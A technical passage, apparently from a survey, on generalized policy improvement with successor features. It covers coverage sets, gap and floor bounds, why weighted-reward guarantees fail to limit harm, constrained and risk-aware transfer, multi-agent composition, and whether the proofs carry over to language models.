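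Such a collection, called a convex coverage set, contains an optimal policy for every weighting on the simplex. Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva (2022), in *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features*, proved that GPI over a convex coverage set is also optimal for all of them. This follows because GPI is at least as good as the best component, which is already optimal. GPI is useful while the set is incomplete, since with a complete set an agent could do equally well by picking the right component at the start and keeping it.

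### Finding the set with optimistic linear support

Alegre and colleagues build the set by training one policy at a time and calculating which weighting to train on next. In the example above, their algorithm would run as follows.

1. Train at the corners of the simplex. This gives (10, 0) and (0, 10), whose values at weights (x, 1 − x) are 10x and 10 − 10x.
2. Find the corner weights, where the best stored policy changes. The two lines cross at x = 0.5, where both are worth 5.
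3. Calculate how much a new policy could gain there. Nothing can collect more than 10 of either goal, because the stored policies are optimal at the corners, so the most optimistic value at x = 0.5 is 10.
4. Train at x = 0.5. The result is (7, 7), with a value of 7.
5. The corner weights are now x = 0.3 and x = 0.7. Training at each of them finds nothing better than 7, so the set is complete.

A 1988 theorem by Cheng shows that the stored policies' largest shortfall always occurs at a corner weight, so checking only those weights is enough. A developer can use the optimistic values to choose the order of training and to decide when to stop early. After step 4, linear programming shows that no policy can be worth more than 8.2 at either of the new corner weights, so a developer willing to accept a loss of 1.2 can skip the last two runs.

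The number of training runs grows with the number of policies in the set plus the number of its corner weights (3 + 2 in the example). Each run must find an optimal policy. If a run only comes within ε of optimal, the final set is guaranteed only to within ε of optimal. The guarantee applies to returns from the usual starting states and to non-negative weights. A negative weight requires a sign-reversed copy of the feature, which counts as another goal.

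Alegre and colleagues prove that, for an incomplete set, the worst gap over all weightings is no larger than either the shortfall of the best single component at the worst weighting or Theorem 2's bound at the weighting furthest from any trained one.

In practice GPI can make up for many missing policies. In Deep Sea Treasure, a standard test that trades off the value of a treasure against the time a submarine needs to reach it, GPI over only three stored policies reproduced the entire convex coverage set. In a simulated robot arm with four targets, where neural networks estimated ψ, the algorithm needed five training runs to reach a level that competing methods, including one that chose weightings at random, had not matched after about three times as many. One competitor always trained for the weighting at which its current policies earned least. It stopped improving early, because the weighting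 with the lowest return may be a hard task on which the agent can't do any better.

### Fewer policies and a learned controller

*Constructing an Optimal Behavior Basis for the Option Keyboard* (Alegre, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) points out that the size of a convex coverage set often grows exponentially with the number of goals, and proposes an alternative that needs no more policies and often far fewer. It builds on the option keyboard, in which a learned meta-policy chooses a temporary weighting z based on the current state, and the agent applies GPI with z in place of w. A commuter who cares about coffee and distance equally might act as if only coffee mattered until reaching the cafe, then as if only distance mattered.

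The algorithm starts with one component policy and trains the meta-policy to perform as well as possible with it. It then checks the corner weights, and trains another component only if the combination still cannot produce some optimal policy. Alegre and colleagues prove that the final combination is optimal for every weighting on the simplex. It can also solve some tasks whose rewards are not linear in the features, which no convex coverage set can guarantee. Alegre and colleagues argue that the meta-policy is usually easier to learn than another component, because it can often keep the same z for many steps.

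This saving weakens the guarantee. GPI with weights z guarantees a minimum return under z, but the user's reward uses w. A poorly trained meta-policy could therefore get a lower return under w than one of the components would alone, which can't happen with plain GPI and exact values.

### Deciding whether the stored policies are good enough

Weightings often arrive one at a time, and the practical question is then whether to train a new policy for the latest one. Nemecek and Parr answer it by calculating an upper and a lower bound on the optimal value. The lower bound is the value of the best stored policy. For the upper bound, they write the new weighting as a combination of trained ones with non-negative coefficients, w = α₁w₁ + α₂w₂ + …. Then

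V*_w(s) ≤ α₁V₁(s) + α₂V₂(s) + …

where V_i(s) is the value of component i, from state s, under its own weighting. The reason is simple: whatever policy is best for w, it can't earn more under w₁ than the policy that is optimal for w₁, and the same is true of the other weightings. Linear programming finds the combination with the lowest upper bound, and errors in the stored values widen the interval.

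Suppose the store holds policies with value vectors (10, 0), (0, 10) and (7, 7), trained at (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5), and the new weighting is (0.6, 0.4). The best stored policy is worth 7. Since (0.6, 0.4) = 0.8 × (0.5, 0.5) + 0.2 × (1, 0), the optimal value is at most 0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × 10 = 7.6. The possible gain is less than 9% of the current value, so an agent with a threshold of 10% keeps its existing policies. GPI does at least as well as the best stored policy, so its gap from the optimal value is also at most 0.6. With γ = 0.9 and φ_max = 1, Theorem 2 would allow a gap of 2.8. The new bound has no factor of 1/(1 − γ), which is a large advantage when γ is close to 1.

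Nemecek and Parr tried this in a grid world with 12 base tasks and 1,573 further ones. With a threshold of 10%, the agent avoided learning a new policy about two thirds of the time. Theorem 2's bound was much looser, even though they calculated it from the weightings of all the tasks seen so far. In a second world, where the reward depended on the terrain, a threshold of 1% reduced the number of stored policies by about a third. With a robot arm, the stored policies were close to the best ones, but the upper bound stayed well above their performance when the threshold was loose. Because the bound didn't show how good the stored policies were, the agent would have trained more of them for little gain.

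The upper bound is the same one that Alegre and colleagues use to set their training order. They proved that the two linear programs are duals, meaning two formulations of one problem with the same answer. Both calculations can therefore be wrong if a stored policy isn't optimal for the weighting it was trained on. If training at (1, 0) had stopped at a policy worth 9 when 10 was possible, the calculated "upper bound" could lie below the true optimum, and the agent would then decide that its stored policies were sufficient when they weren't.

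### Correcting value estimates at new weightings

Non-negative combinations of the trained weightings exclude many others. For example, (1, −1) is not a non-negative combination of (1, 0) and (0, 1). Kim, Park and Kim (2022), in *Constrained GPI for Zero-Shot Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, extended the interval to any linear combination. When a trained weighting has a negative coefficient, the upper bound must use the lowest total discounted reward the agent could collect under that weighting. The lowest possible reward per step, divided by 1 − γ, is a safe value for this minimum.

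They then used the interval to correct the universal successor features of Borsa and colleagues, a network that predicts ψ for policies that have not been stored. The correction moves any estimate outside the interval to the nearest bound and requires no further training.

To illustrate this with the table of ψ values in the previous section, suppose that policy 1 is optimal for (1, 0), policy 2 is optimal for (0, 1), and no feature is ever negative. At the weighting (1, −1), action a is worth at least 4, because policy 1 collects (4, 0) after it. Action b is worth at most 1, because even the best policy for goal 1 collects only 1 after b, and goal 2 can only subtract from that. If the network estimates 3 for a and 6 for b, ordinary GPI takes b. The correction raises the estimate for a to 4 and lowers the estimate for b to 1, so the agent takes a.

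Such errors were common in experiments by Kim and colleagues. They trained agents to collect objects in a grid, with one type of object rewarded at a time, and tested them on tasks where each type was worth either 1 or −1. With two types of object, the upper bound changed 43% of the highest value estimates, and the corrections together changed 22% of the agent's actions. With four types, the figures were 47% and 21%. Returns improved in both cases. They also improved in a three-dimensional room where the agent saw only camera images and had to reach goals in the half of the room not used in training. When the agent trained only on nearby goals and was tested on distant ones, the correction still helped, but performance remained much worse.

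The upper bound is loose when the lowest possible reward is very low, and the whole interval is unreliable if the network is inaccurate even at the trained weightings. Kim and colleagues' calculations ignored the network's error at those weightings, so the theorem's guarantee doesn't strictly apply to their corrected estimates. The theorem also bounds only the optimal value at the new weighting, not the return of the agent that acts on the corrected estimates.

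The table compares the results. All of them except that of Nikulski and colleagues assume that actions have the same effects as before.

| Result | What it assumes | What it promises |
|---|---|---|
| Barreto and colleagues, 2016 | Reward is φ · w; each component is optimal for its own weighting; values are within ε | Gap of at most 2/(1 − γ) · (φ_max · distance + ε) |
| Barreto and colleagues, 2018 | Any reward, with a weighted sum of features standing in for it | The same kind of bound plus a term for the misfit |
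| Reinke and Alameda-Pineda | Reward is any function of the features; the agent stores how often each feature value occurs | The same kind of bound with no misfit term |
| Nikulski and colleagues | Rewards and transition probabilities are both weighted sums of known features | The same kind of bound plus two terms for changed transitions |
| Alegre and colleagues, 2022 | Non-negative weights; a complete convex coverage set; exact values | No gap at any weighting |
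| Alegre and colleagues, 2025 | Non-negative weights; an optimal meta-policy as well as suitable components | No gap at any weighting, with no more policies than a convex coverage set |
| Nemecek and Parr | New weighting is a non-negative combination of trained ones; components are optimal | An interval containing the optimal value, and so a gap bound for GPI |
| Kim and colleagues | New weighting is any linear combination of trained ones; a known minimum reward | An interval containing the optimal value, usable for correcting estimates |

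## Why a floor on weighted reward does not limit behaviour

A recombined policy can meet every guarantee described so far, and even be the best possible policy for its weighting, while causing harm that none of its components caused. This can happen even when the stored values are exact and harm is one of the measured features.

### A harmful option between two harmless ones

Suppose an agent makes a single choice among three options, and three features describe the result: benefit A, benefit B and harm.

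| Option | (A, B, harm) | Value at (1, 0, −0.3) | Value at (0, 1, −0.3) | Value at (0.5, 0.5, −0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | (0, 1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | (0.9, 0.9, 1) | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

A component trained at the first weighting picks option 1, and one trained at the second picks option 2. Neither causes harm, however often a developer tests it. Now suppose a user wants A and B to count equally, with the same penalty for harm. GPI compares all three options and picks option 3, which neither component takes and which always causes harm.

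The floor guarantee holds, since 0.6 is more than the 0.5 that either component would earn. The gap from the best possible policy is zero, because option 3 is the best choice for these weights. Compared with a harmless option, option 3 adds 0.4 in benefits, which outweighs its added penalty of 0.3.

With weights (x, 1 − x, −0.3), option 3 wins whenever x is between 0.4 and 0.6. For a general harm weight −h, option 3 is worth 0.9 − h, while the better harmless option is always worth at least 0.5, so option 3 never wins if the harm weight is more negative than −0.4. Testing the components can't show whether the penalty is large enough, because they would make the same choices with h = 0, where option 3 would win for every x between 0.1 and 0.9.

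The new weighting lies exactly halfway between two tested ones, so staying between trained weightings does not prevent unfamiliar behaviour. The best choice for a compromise between two goals can be very different from the best choice for either. In a longer task, option 3 could be the first step into states that neither component visited in testing.

The same ability lets GPI make up for missing policies, as it did in Deep Sea Treasure. Here, the training algorithm of Alegre and colleagues would have trained a component at the midpoint, which is a corner weight, and testing that component would have revealed the harm. A complete convex coverage set that also covers different harm weights gives a stronger assurance. The GPI policy then causes exactly as much measured harm as one of its components, except at weightings where the best policy changes, because at all other weightings the optimal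 policies have the same expected feature totals. An incomplete set doesn't give this assurance, and neither kind of set gives any assurance about a harm that isn't a feature.

### How much harm the floor allows

The floor does imply a limit on harm, though usually a weak one. Write R for a policy's expected total benefit under the current weights, H for its expected total harm, and h for the penalty per unit of harm. For the GPI policy π and any component i, the floor is

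R_π − h·H_π ≥ R_i − h·H_i

Rearranging gives

H_π ≤ H_i + (R_π − R_i) / h

The recombined policy can cause extra harm only if it gains at least h in benefit for each unit of extra harm. In the example, the gain in benefit is 0.4 and h is 0.3, so the floor allows up to 1.33 units of extra harm. Option 3 causes 1 unit.

In long tasks the possible gain is much larger. With γ = 0.99 and benefits between 0 and 1 per step, it can reach 100, so keeping the extra discounted harm below 0.05 would require h = 2,000. At this value of h, if every useful action carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of one unit of harm, the expected penalty is 2 per action. This exceeds the maximum benefit of 1, so the agent's best policy is to do nothing.

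### Wrong values in unfamiliar states

A policy can also cause harm in a new state because its stored values are wrong there. Suppose option 3 causes 2 units of harm, but the stored estimate is 1. GPI still calculates its value as 0.6 and picks it, although its true value is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3. The agent now earns less than either component, and better estimates would prevent the choice. In the original example, the estimates are already exact and option 3 is best for the given weights, so more data would not change the choice.

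A policy that moves into new states often reaches ones with little data. *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) describes two sources of error in agents that train without rewards and infer the reward weights w later: inaccurate reconstruction of the reward from the features, and a shift in which states the policy visits. The usual method fits w by least squares over all states, which can leave the reconstructed reward inaccurate where the true reward is highest.

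### Harm as a constraint

If harm is a constraint instead of a weight, the agent maximises benefit subject to a limit on expected harm. With a limit of zero, it picks option 1 or 2 no matter how much benefit option 3 offers. The developer no longer has to guess the largest benefit that a harmful option could offer.

Limits above zero are more complicated. If the limit is 0.05, the best policy at equal weights takes option 3 5% of the time and a harmless option the rest of the time, which gives an average benefit of 0.52. The usual way to find such a policy, as *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) explains, is to subtract λ times the harm from the reward and adjust λ until the policy meets the limit. For a fixed λ, this is ordinary reinforcement learning with a harm weight of −λ.

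In the example, the right multiplier is 0.4, the threshold found above, where all three options tie. The agent always takes option 3 below that weight and never takes it above, so no fixed weight makes it take option 3 exactly 5% of the time. *ReLOAD* (Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2023) calls the belief that the right fixed weight is enough the "scalarization fallacy". An ordinary problem always has an optimal policy that never randomises, but a constrained one may not.

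A library trained only on weighted sums can therefore lack the policy that a constraint requires. In *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities*, Bagatella, Rupf and colleagues (2026) show the same problem in an example with one state and two actions, where the goal is to take both actions equally often. Every weighted reward has an optimal policy that always takes one action, so the library may never include the even mixture. They address this by rewarding randomness during training, which adds stochastic policies to the library.

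Training can also fail to settle on a policy. Moskovitz and colleagues trained a simulated walker to keep its height below a limit, and individual training runs swung between walking normally and lying on the ground. The average over training approaches the right answer, but the developer deploys only the last policy. Their algorithm corrects each update using the change since the previous one, and they prove that this makes the last policy converge in the idealised problem.

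In *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) instead keep adjusting λ while the agent operates. The policy receives the current λ as an input and switches behaviour as λ changes. They prove that average harm over an unlimited run meets the limit with probability one, and that average reward is close to the best possible.

This guarantee constrains short runs only weakly. Suppose the three-option choice recurs, and λ starts at 0 and changes by 0.1 × (harm − 0.05) after each choice. The agent takes option 3 five times in a row before λ exceeds 0.4. After that, it takes option 3 about once in every 20 choices, as intended.

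A limit on expected harm also doesn't distinguish frequent small harms from rare large ones. One unit of harm in one run out of 20 and 100 units in one run out of 2,000 both average 0.05 units per run. *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* allows constraints on a function of the total harm in a run, which can penalise large totals more heavily. The policy may then need to track the harm so far, because the current state alone may not be enough to choose a good action.

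### Constrained transfer with successor features

Successor features make it easy to evaluate stored policies against a new constraint, because expected harm is another weighted sum. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Safety-Constrained Policy Transfer with Successor Features*, point out that plain GPI doesn't ensure the new policy meets the constraint. Their agent estimates a weight λ for each new task, then scores each action under every stored policy as benefit minus λ times harm and takes the action with the highest score.

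The proven gap bound is similar to the one in the previous section. It grows with the distance between the old and new benefit weights, with the difference between the constraints and their multipliers, and with errors in λ and the stored values. The bound applies to benefit plus λ times the margin by which the policy meets the limit, so a policy can make up for breaking the limit by earning more benefit.

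In the three-option example, with a limit of 0.05 and λ = 0.4, the best constrained policy scores 0.52. A policy that always takes option 3 also scores 0.9 − 0.4 × (1 − 0.05) = 0.52, so its shortfall is zero even though it causes 20 times the permitted harm.

Estimating λ is also difficult. To avoid training on the new task, Feng and colleagues calculate λ from the totals of the stored policies, raising it when the best of them breaks the limit and lowering it otherwise. In the example, neither stored policy causes any harm, so the estimate is zero, and GPI then values option 3 at 0.9 and takes it. The method's assumption that some mixture of stored policies meets the limit holds here, but the estimate is still wrong because the stored policies it is based on cause no harm.

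A simpler rule is to choose the best component among those whose expected harm is within the limit, and follow it to the end. This limits expected harm if the stored totals are right, but it gives up the switching that makes GPI better than its components.

Feng and colleagues tested their method in a four-room grid with traps, on a simulated robot arm with unsafe regions, and on a robot that had to cross a room. The method generally led to fewer failures than methods that added the cost to the reward or penalised variance. In the four-room grid, estimating λ also led to fewer failures than fixing it at 0 or 1. Failures still occurred, partly because the agents were exploring as they learned.

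### Penalising risk

Another approach keeps a single score but lowers it when the outcome is uncertain. Gimelfarb, Sanner and colleagues (2021), in *Risk-Aware Transfer in Reinforcement Learning using Successor Features*, replace the expected total reward with the entropic utility

U_β[R] = (1/β) · log E[ exp(βR) ] ≈ E[R] + (β/2) · Var[R]

Here R is the random total reward, and a negative β makes the agent averse to variance. The agent stores the covariances of the feature totals along with ψ so that it can apply a new weighting w. It approximates the value of an action as ψ · w + (β/2) · wᵀΣw, where Σ is the covariance matrix.

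Gimelfarb and colleagues prove a floor and a gap bound for this utility. With n steps left and value errors of at most ε, the recombined policy's utility is at most 2nε below that of the best component. If the components are optimal for their own tasks, it is also at most 2n(δ + ε) below that of the best possible policy, where δ is the largest difference in one-step reward between the new task and the nearest trained task.

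The floor holds only if the agent evaluates the stored policies with the risk-averse utility as well. Gimelfarb and colleagues demonstrate this in a grid with two types of trap. One stored policy came from a task where both types carried a penalty of 20, and the other from a task where neither carried a penalty. In the new task, only one type did. The agent combined the two policies into the best risk-averse route when it used risk-averse evaluation, but not when it used ordinary expected values, even though both stored policies were risk-averse.

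In the three-option example, risk aversion changes nothing because option 3 causes its harm with certainty, so the variance of its reward is zero and its value stays at 0.6. If option 3 instead caused 10 units of harm with probability 0.1, expected harm would still be 1, but the variance of the reward would be 0.81. With β = −1, the approximate value would fall to about 0.2, and the agent would choose a harmless option.

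In experiments, penalising variance reduced accidents but did not eliminate them. The theorems guarantee a level of utility and do not bound the failure rate. Over 128 tasks in a four-room world with randomly activated traps, failures gradually fell for the risk-averse agent and rose slightly for an agent using ordinary successor features. The risk-averse agent also earned less, because it avoided objects in dangerous rooms. On a robot arm with 8 test targets, the risk-averse agent failed considerably less often than the risk-neutral version, even though most of the danger zones lay around targets it had not trained on. Feng and colleagues also found that a variance penalty makes an agent avoid uncertain benefits, such as objects that pay out only 5% of the time.

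### Teams that recombine separately

Suppose two robots share a doorway, and in their stored joint policy both wait. Each robot's successor features predict a good result if it goes through while the other keeps waiting. If both apply GPI, both go through and collide. The predictions were correct for the stored policy but became wrong when the other robot changed its behaviour.

Zhao and Li (2026) prove in *Is Per-Agent Policy Composition Safe?* that such failures can occur even when each agent's reward depends only on the current situation and its own action. Their example has two agents, two stages and two actions. The rewards after weighting the features are as follows.

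| Situation | Agent 1: action 0 | Agent 1: action 1 | Agent 2: action 0 | Agent 2: action 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First stage | 33 | 48 | 56 | 94 |
| Second stage, if first actions matched | 36 | 60 | 119 | 84 |
| Second stage, if they differed | 101 | 27 | 59 | 34 |

In the better of two stored joint policies, agent 1 starts with action 0 and agent 2 with action 1, and then both take action 0. The team earns 33 + 94 + 101 + 59 = 287.

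Now each agent applies GPI to its own values. Agent 1 keeps action 0, which it values at 134, because it values switching at only 84. Agent 2 values action 1 at 94 + 59 = 153 and action 0 at 56 + 119 = 175, so it switches to action 0. The first actions now match, the agents earn 60 and 119 in the second stage, and the team's total is 268.

The other stored policy is worth 213, so the team's 268 is below the best stored policy but above the worst. Without that second policy, the agents would make the same choices, and the team would do worse than every policy in its library. A central controller that applies GPI to joint actions earns 321, the maximum.

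Zhao and Li attribute the failure to outdated values. Agent 1's estimate of 134 was based on agent 2 keeping its action, but agent 2 switched, and agent 1 received only 93. A second cause in this example is that agent 2's values cover only its own reward. Its estimate of 175 was correct, and switching raised its reward by 22, but its values left out the 41 that agent 1 lost.

From one agent's point of view, a teammate's new policy changes the transition probabilities. Nikulski and colleagues bound the effect of such changes for a single agent. However, their measure of the mismatch can reach its maximum when behaviour changes completely, and the bound then gives little assurance.

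### Restoring the guarantee for teams

Zhao and Li prove that separate recombination is at least as good as every stored joint policy if two conditions hold:

- Separate choices must be able to produce the best joint action. If the best action for each agent depends on what another agent chooses at the same moment, this may fail.
- The stored successor features must still be correct for the policy that the team actually follows after recombination.

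The second condition holds if each agent's movements and features depend only on its own state and actions. Two robots in separate rooms would meet this condition, but not if they shared a doorway. In the 287-point example, the first condition holds but the second fails.

The safe alternative is synchronized composition. In each state, the whole team switches to the stored joint policy with the highest value there. Each agent then acts with teammates whose behaviour matches its stored values, so the GPI proof still holds. Zhao and Li call this rule unconditionally safe, although the proof requires correct values for the actual reward.

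The rule can't take one agent's behaviour from one stored policy and another agent's from a different one. With four stored policies and five agents, it selects from four joint policies in each state, while choosing a policy separately for each agent would allow 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations. The rule is therefore poorly suited to tasks in which agents have different goals.

Zhao and Li measured this trade-off with two agents on a 5 × 5 grid. When the agents' best areas were separate, separate recombination returned about 38 and the synchronized rule about 23. When the areas overlapped and attempts to enter the same cell always caused a collision, separate recombination returned 7 and the synchronized rule 31. With five agents in the overlapping case, separate recombination returned −37 and the synchronized rule 47. The features did not include the collision penalty, so missing information and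 outdated values both contributed to these losses.

The synchronized rule failed for the same reason when the library included a policy that sent both agents to the contested area. It overvalued that policy and achieved a return of 7, although another stored policy had a return of 31.

Zhao and Li also trained a controller to choose a stored policy for each agent, using successor features that take the teammates' weightings into account. The controller has no proof of safety. It usually matched or exceeded both fixed rules, but in one grid setting it earned a return of 28 while the synchronized rule earned 31.

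The largest test had 196 traffic signals on a simulated Manhattan street grid. The features were queue length, waiting time, pressure (a measure of congestion) and speed. Signals either shared one weighting or each had its own.

| Goals and method | Return | Completed trips | Average wait (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared: separate recombination | 2,009 | 368 | 10.35 |
| Shared: synchronized | 1,993 | 356 | 11.95 |
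| Shared: learned controller | 2,165 | 518 | 6.60 |
| Different: separate recombination | 1,515 | 337 | 8.57 |
| Different: synchronized | 1,527 | 352 | 8.50 |
| Different: learned controller | 1,650 | 483 | 5.48 |

The learned controller did best on all three measures. The two fixed rules nearly tied, and Zhao and Li don't claim that either is better, so this test doesn't show that separate recombination is dangerous in traffic. It does show that the synchronized rule can fall below its own floor, because its return dropped from 2,032 with one stored policy to 1,993 with five. With correct values, adding policies could not have lowered the return below that of the first policy.

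## Do the successor-feature proofs hold for language models

The GPI proofs assume nothing specific to robots, so they also cover a model that chooses tokens, provided the same premises hold. Actions must have fixed effects, the reward must be φ · w, and the stored values must be accurate. The gap bound also requires each component to be optimal for its own weighting. Text satisfies some of these premises better than a robot's environment does, and others much worse.

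### Fixed dynamics

The proofs assume that actions have fixed effects. This holds when a language model writes a single answer, because choosing a token only adds it to the text. *Spectral Souping* (Chow, Tennenholtz and colleagues, 2026) defines the transition this way. The transition is the same for every user and every weighting, so the stored values can't be made wrong by a change in what actions do, such as the roadworks on the commuter's route.

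The floor is slightly stronger here than in a world with random transitions. GPI always takes the token with the highest value, so it writes a single response to each prompt. With exact values, that response scores at least as high as each component's responses do on average. This holds even if the components sample their tokens, as language models usually do, because the best token is worth at least as much as the average over a component's random choices.

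The proofs' premise of a fixed Markov decision process becomes doubtful once the language model receives replies. A user's next message, a search tool's results and another agent's move all become part of the state. A Markov decision process allows these replies to be random, but the probability of each reply after a given transcript must stay the same. Changing a search tool's index breaks this condition, as does an agent adapting to the combined model, which is how separate recombination failed in teams.

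When the weighting changes from one user to another, the replies are likely to change too. Suppose a developer learns the stored forecasts from typical users and then applies the weighting of someone who wants very short answers. That person probably also asks different follow-up questions and leaves sooner, so the stored forecasts would be wrong even though the weighting w was right. The bound of Nikulski and colleagues has terms for changed transitions, but using it would require estimating how differently the two kinds of user reply to any transcript.

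Long conversations raise a further problem because models can read only a limited amount of text. Chow and colleagues assume that what happens next depends only on the most recent L steps. If the start of a conversation still affects the user or the score after the model can no longer read it, the remaining text is not a complete state, and the same text can have different values depending on what came before it.

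### Linear preferences

In text, reward models usually supply the features φ, and they can be as complicated as the developer likes. Assuming that reward is linear in φ therefore mainly means assuming that everyone cares about the same d features and differs only in how they weight them. Researchers call such models low-rank, because a table of everyone's rewards for every response would have rank d or less. The assumption is trivially true if there are as many features as people, since each person's reward can be a feature. It is interesting when a few features predict the preferences of people whose data was not used in training.

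Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, tested such a model. It learns the features and a weight vector for each rater from comparisons between pairs of responses. For a new person, it keeps the features fixed and fits only the d weights. Rewards predict comparisons through the Bradley–Terry model:

P(y preferred to y′) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(y) − r(y′))))

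The researchers first used simulated people, who each liked or disliked each of 13 measurable features, such as a response's length and its number of adverbs, so 8,192 different people are possible. The researchers did not give the model these features, so it had to learn its own from 60,829 training examples. With 10 comparisons from each of 500 new people, a version with 32 learned features predicted about 70% of their preferences.

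Refitting the last layer of an ordinary reward model did no better than leaving the model unchanged, so the features have to come from training that distinguishes between raters. Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o performed at about chance when given the same 10 comparisons in their prompts, though both are far weaker than current models.

The simulated people were built to have linear preferences, so this experiment tests whether a model can recover the weights, not whether real preferences are linear. For a more realistic test, Barreto and colleagues replaced the people with published reward models, eight for one dataset and ten for another. In each round they trained on all but one of these models and fitted weights to the remaining one from 50 comparisons. They kept only examples with substantial disagreement. The method matched or beat its baselines in most cases, which is some evidence for a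 shared set of features. However, each reward model averages over many people, so the test leaves out individual quirks.

Others have arrived at similar models. Barreto and colleagues report that two other groups, one led by Shenfeld and the other by Bose, proposed the same architecture at the same time. In a related approach, the ideal point model, each person has a favourite point in feature space and prefers responses close to it. If closeness means squared distance, this is still linear after adding one feature:

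−‖φ − u‖² = −‖φ‖² + 2u · φ − ‖u‖²

Here u is the favourite point. The last term is the same for every response, so it doesn't affect any comparison, and ‖φ‖² is the only extra feature needed. Adding it would also capture the preference of the commuter who likes coffee at a medium temperature.

The linear model was about as accurate as a non-linear method, variational preference learning, but both were wrong almost four times out of ten. Variational preference learning encodes a person's past comparisons as a hidden variable and feeds it to the reward model. On new comparisons from raters in the training data, it predicted 61.49% correctly, and the linear model 61.61%.

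Some preferences don't break down into features. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (2024) gives the example of a person who prefers a football to a basketball without caring about bounciness, colour or size. A developer can add "is a football" as a feature, but only after finding out that it matters.

The gap bound depends on the misfit, which is the largest error in the reward over all responses. Accuracy on pairs is an average over a test set, so the misfit can't be calculated from it. If the reward ranks 30% of pairs wrongly, those pairs could be near-ties that hardly matter, or they could involve responses the person hates.

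More data helps mainly if it comes from more people. Barreto and colleagues prove a bound on the difference between a fixed model's training error and its true error. With m raters who each make n comparisons, and m large, it is roughly

√( 2g · (A/n + B) / m )

where A is the average variance of the error within a rater, B is its variance between raters, and g grows with the required confidence. More comparisons per rater reduce only the A term. For a fixed total number of comparisons, the bound is lowest when every rater makes just one.

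### A gap bound with no factor for length

Theorem 2 has a factor of 1/(1 − γ) because a difference in reward can recur at every step. A reward model usually scores a response once, when it is complete, and in that case the factor disappears. Let R_w(y) = φ(y) · w be the score of a finished response, with no discounting, and let δ_j be the largest difference between R_w(y) and R_{w_j}(y) over all y. The proof of Barreto and colleagues then becomes quite short.

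1. When the weights change from w_j to w, any policy's expected score changes by at most δ_j, however long its responses are.
2. The best policy for w therefore scores at most δ_j more under w than under w_j, and under w_j it can't beat π_j.
3. The score of π_j falls by at most δ_j when the weights change to w.
4. So π_j is within 2δ_j of the best possible score under w. By the floor guarantee, GPI does at least as well.

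With exact values, the gap is at most 2 · min_j δ_j, where δ_j is the most the total score can change between trained weighting j and the new weighting. If each goal's score lies between 0 and 1, moving from equal weights to (0.6, 0.4) changes the total by at most 0.1, so the gap is at most 0.2. If the component policies were trained only at (1, 0) and (0, 1), the bound at equal weights is 1, which guarantees nothing because the total itself lies between 0 and 1. Relative to the range of possible scores, this bound is about as loose as the one in Theorem 2, but it doesn't grow with the number of tokens.

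A two-token example shows that the factor of 2 is necessary. It has three possible responses and one component policy, which is optimal for the old weighting.

| Response | Score under the old weighting | Score under the new weighting |
|---|---|---|
| "Wait" | 0 | 0.02 |
| "Go left" | 0.50 | 1 |
| "Go right" | 0.51 | 0.01 |

The component writes "Go right". Under the new weighting, GPI gives "Go" a value of 0.01, which is the score if the component continues with "right", so GPI writes "Wait" for a score of 0.02. The best response scores 1, so the loss is 0.98. The largest difference between the two columns is 0.5, so the bound is 1.

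Step 2 assumes that π_j has the highest possible expected score under w_j. Language models trained with a KL penalty usually fall short of that maximum. In the earlier example with plain and joking answers, the model trained with β = 1 gave the joke, worth 2, only 45% of the time, so its average score was 0.9, or 1.1 below the maximum.

Steps 1 to 3 still work if the objective includes the penalty. A policy's KL divergence from the reference model doesn't depend on w, so it cancels in each comparison, and following π_j comes within 2δ_j of the best penalised score. Step 4 then fails, because GPI's floor covers only the unpenalised score. The KL divergence can be large. A policy that always writes the same response y has a KL divergence of log(1 / π_ref(y)), which is about 139 for a response of 200 tokens to which the reference model gives probability 0.5 each. A developer with KL-trained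 components therefore has a bound on the gap to the best penalised score when using one component, and a floor on the unpenalised score when using GPI to switch between them, but no single result that combines the two.

### Small errors at every token

Suppose every value estimate is within ε of the true value. The chosen token may be overrated by ε and the best one underrated by ε, so each choice can lose up to 2ε. Adding a token changes the text in a known way, so nothing else is lost between choices, and a response of T tokens falls short of the floor by at most 2εT. With ε = 0.01, this bound is 1 at 50 tokens and 20 at 1,000 tokens. Values range only from 0 to 1, so the guarantee is empty from 50 tokens on.

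This is a worst case, as in the discounted version. An error shared by all the candidates doesn't change their order, so a value model that is always 0.1 too high would make the same choices as a perfect one. The dangerous errors are those that repeatedly favour the wrong token, such as slightly overrating every phrase that sounds confident.

Choosing less often reduces the maximum loss. If each component writes a block of 50 tokens and the developer keeps the block with the highest estimated value, a response of 1,000 tokens involves 20 choices and can lose at most 0.4. Choosing one component at the start can lose at most 0.02 but gives up all the benefit of switching. For agents that use tools, a whole action is a natural block. *From Outcomes to Steps* (2026) trains language agents for tasks such as online shopping and gives every token in an action the same credit, based on the action's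 estimated contribution to success.

### Where the values would come from

For every component and candidate token, GPI requires the expected score of the finished response if that component wrote the rest. The direct way to estimate this is to have the component finish the response many times and average the scores. With two components, ten candidates from each and a 1,000-token response, a single completion per candidate takes about 10 million tokens. If scores have a standard deviation of 0.5, getting the standard error down to 0.01 takes 2,500 completions per estimate, or about 25 billion tokens for one answer.

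A trained value model takes much less compute to run, but one that predicts only a single score needs new training for each weighting. Successor features avoid this retraining in text, as in other domains. The developer could train them by running each component and scoring its responses with every reward model.

The weak point is the value network's accuracy on unfamiliar text. A recombined response may begin in one model's style and continue in another's, producing text that neither model would have written alone. The value network's forecasts must be accurate on this mixed text too, but it may have seen few examples. Forecasts based on fresh completions avoid this problem because the completions start from the actual text.

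In *Natural Language Actor-Critic* (2025), a "language successor model" writes several forecasts of what may happen after an action, and a language model summarises them into an evaluation. In principle, a developer could judge the same forecasts under a new weighting, but there is no obvious way to establish an ε for a forecast written in text.

### Collab

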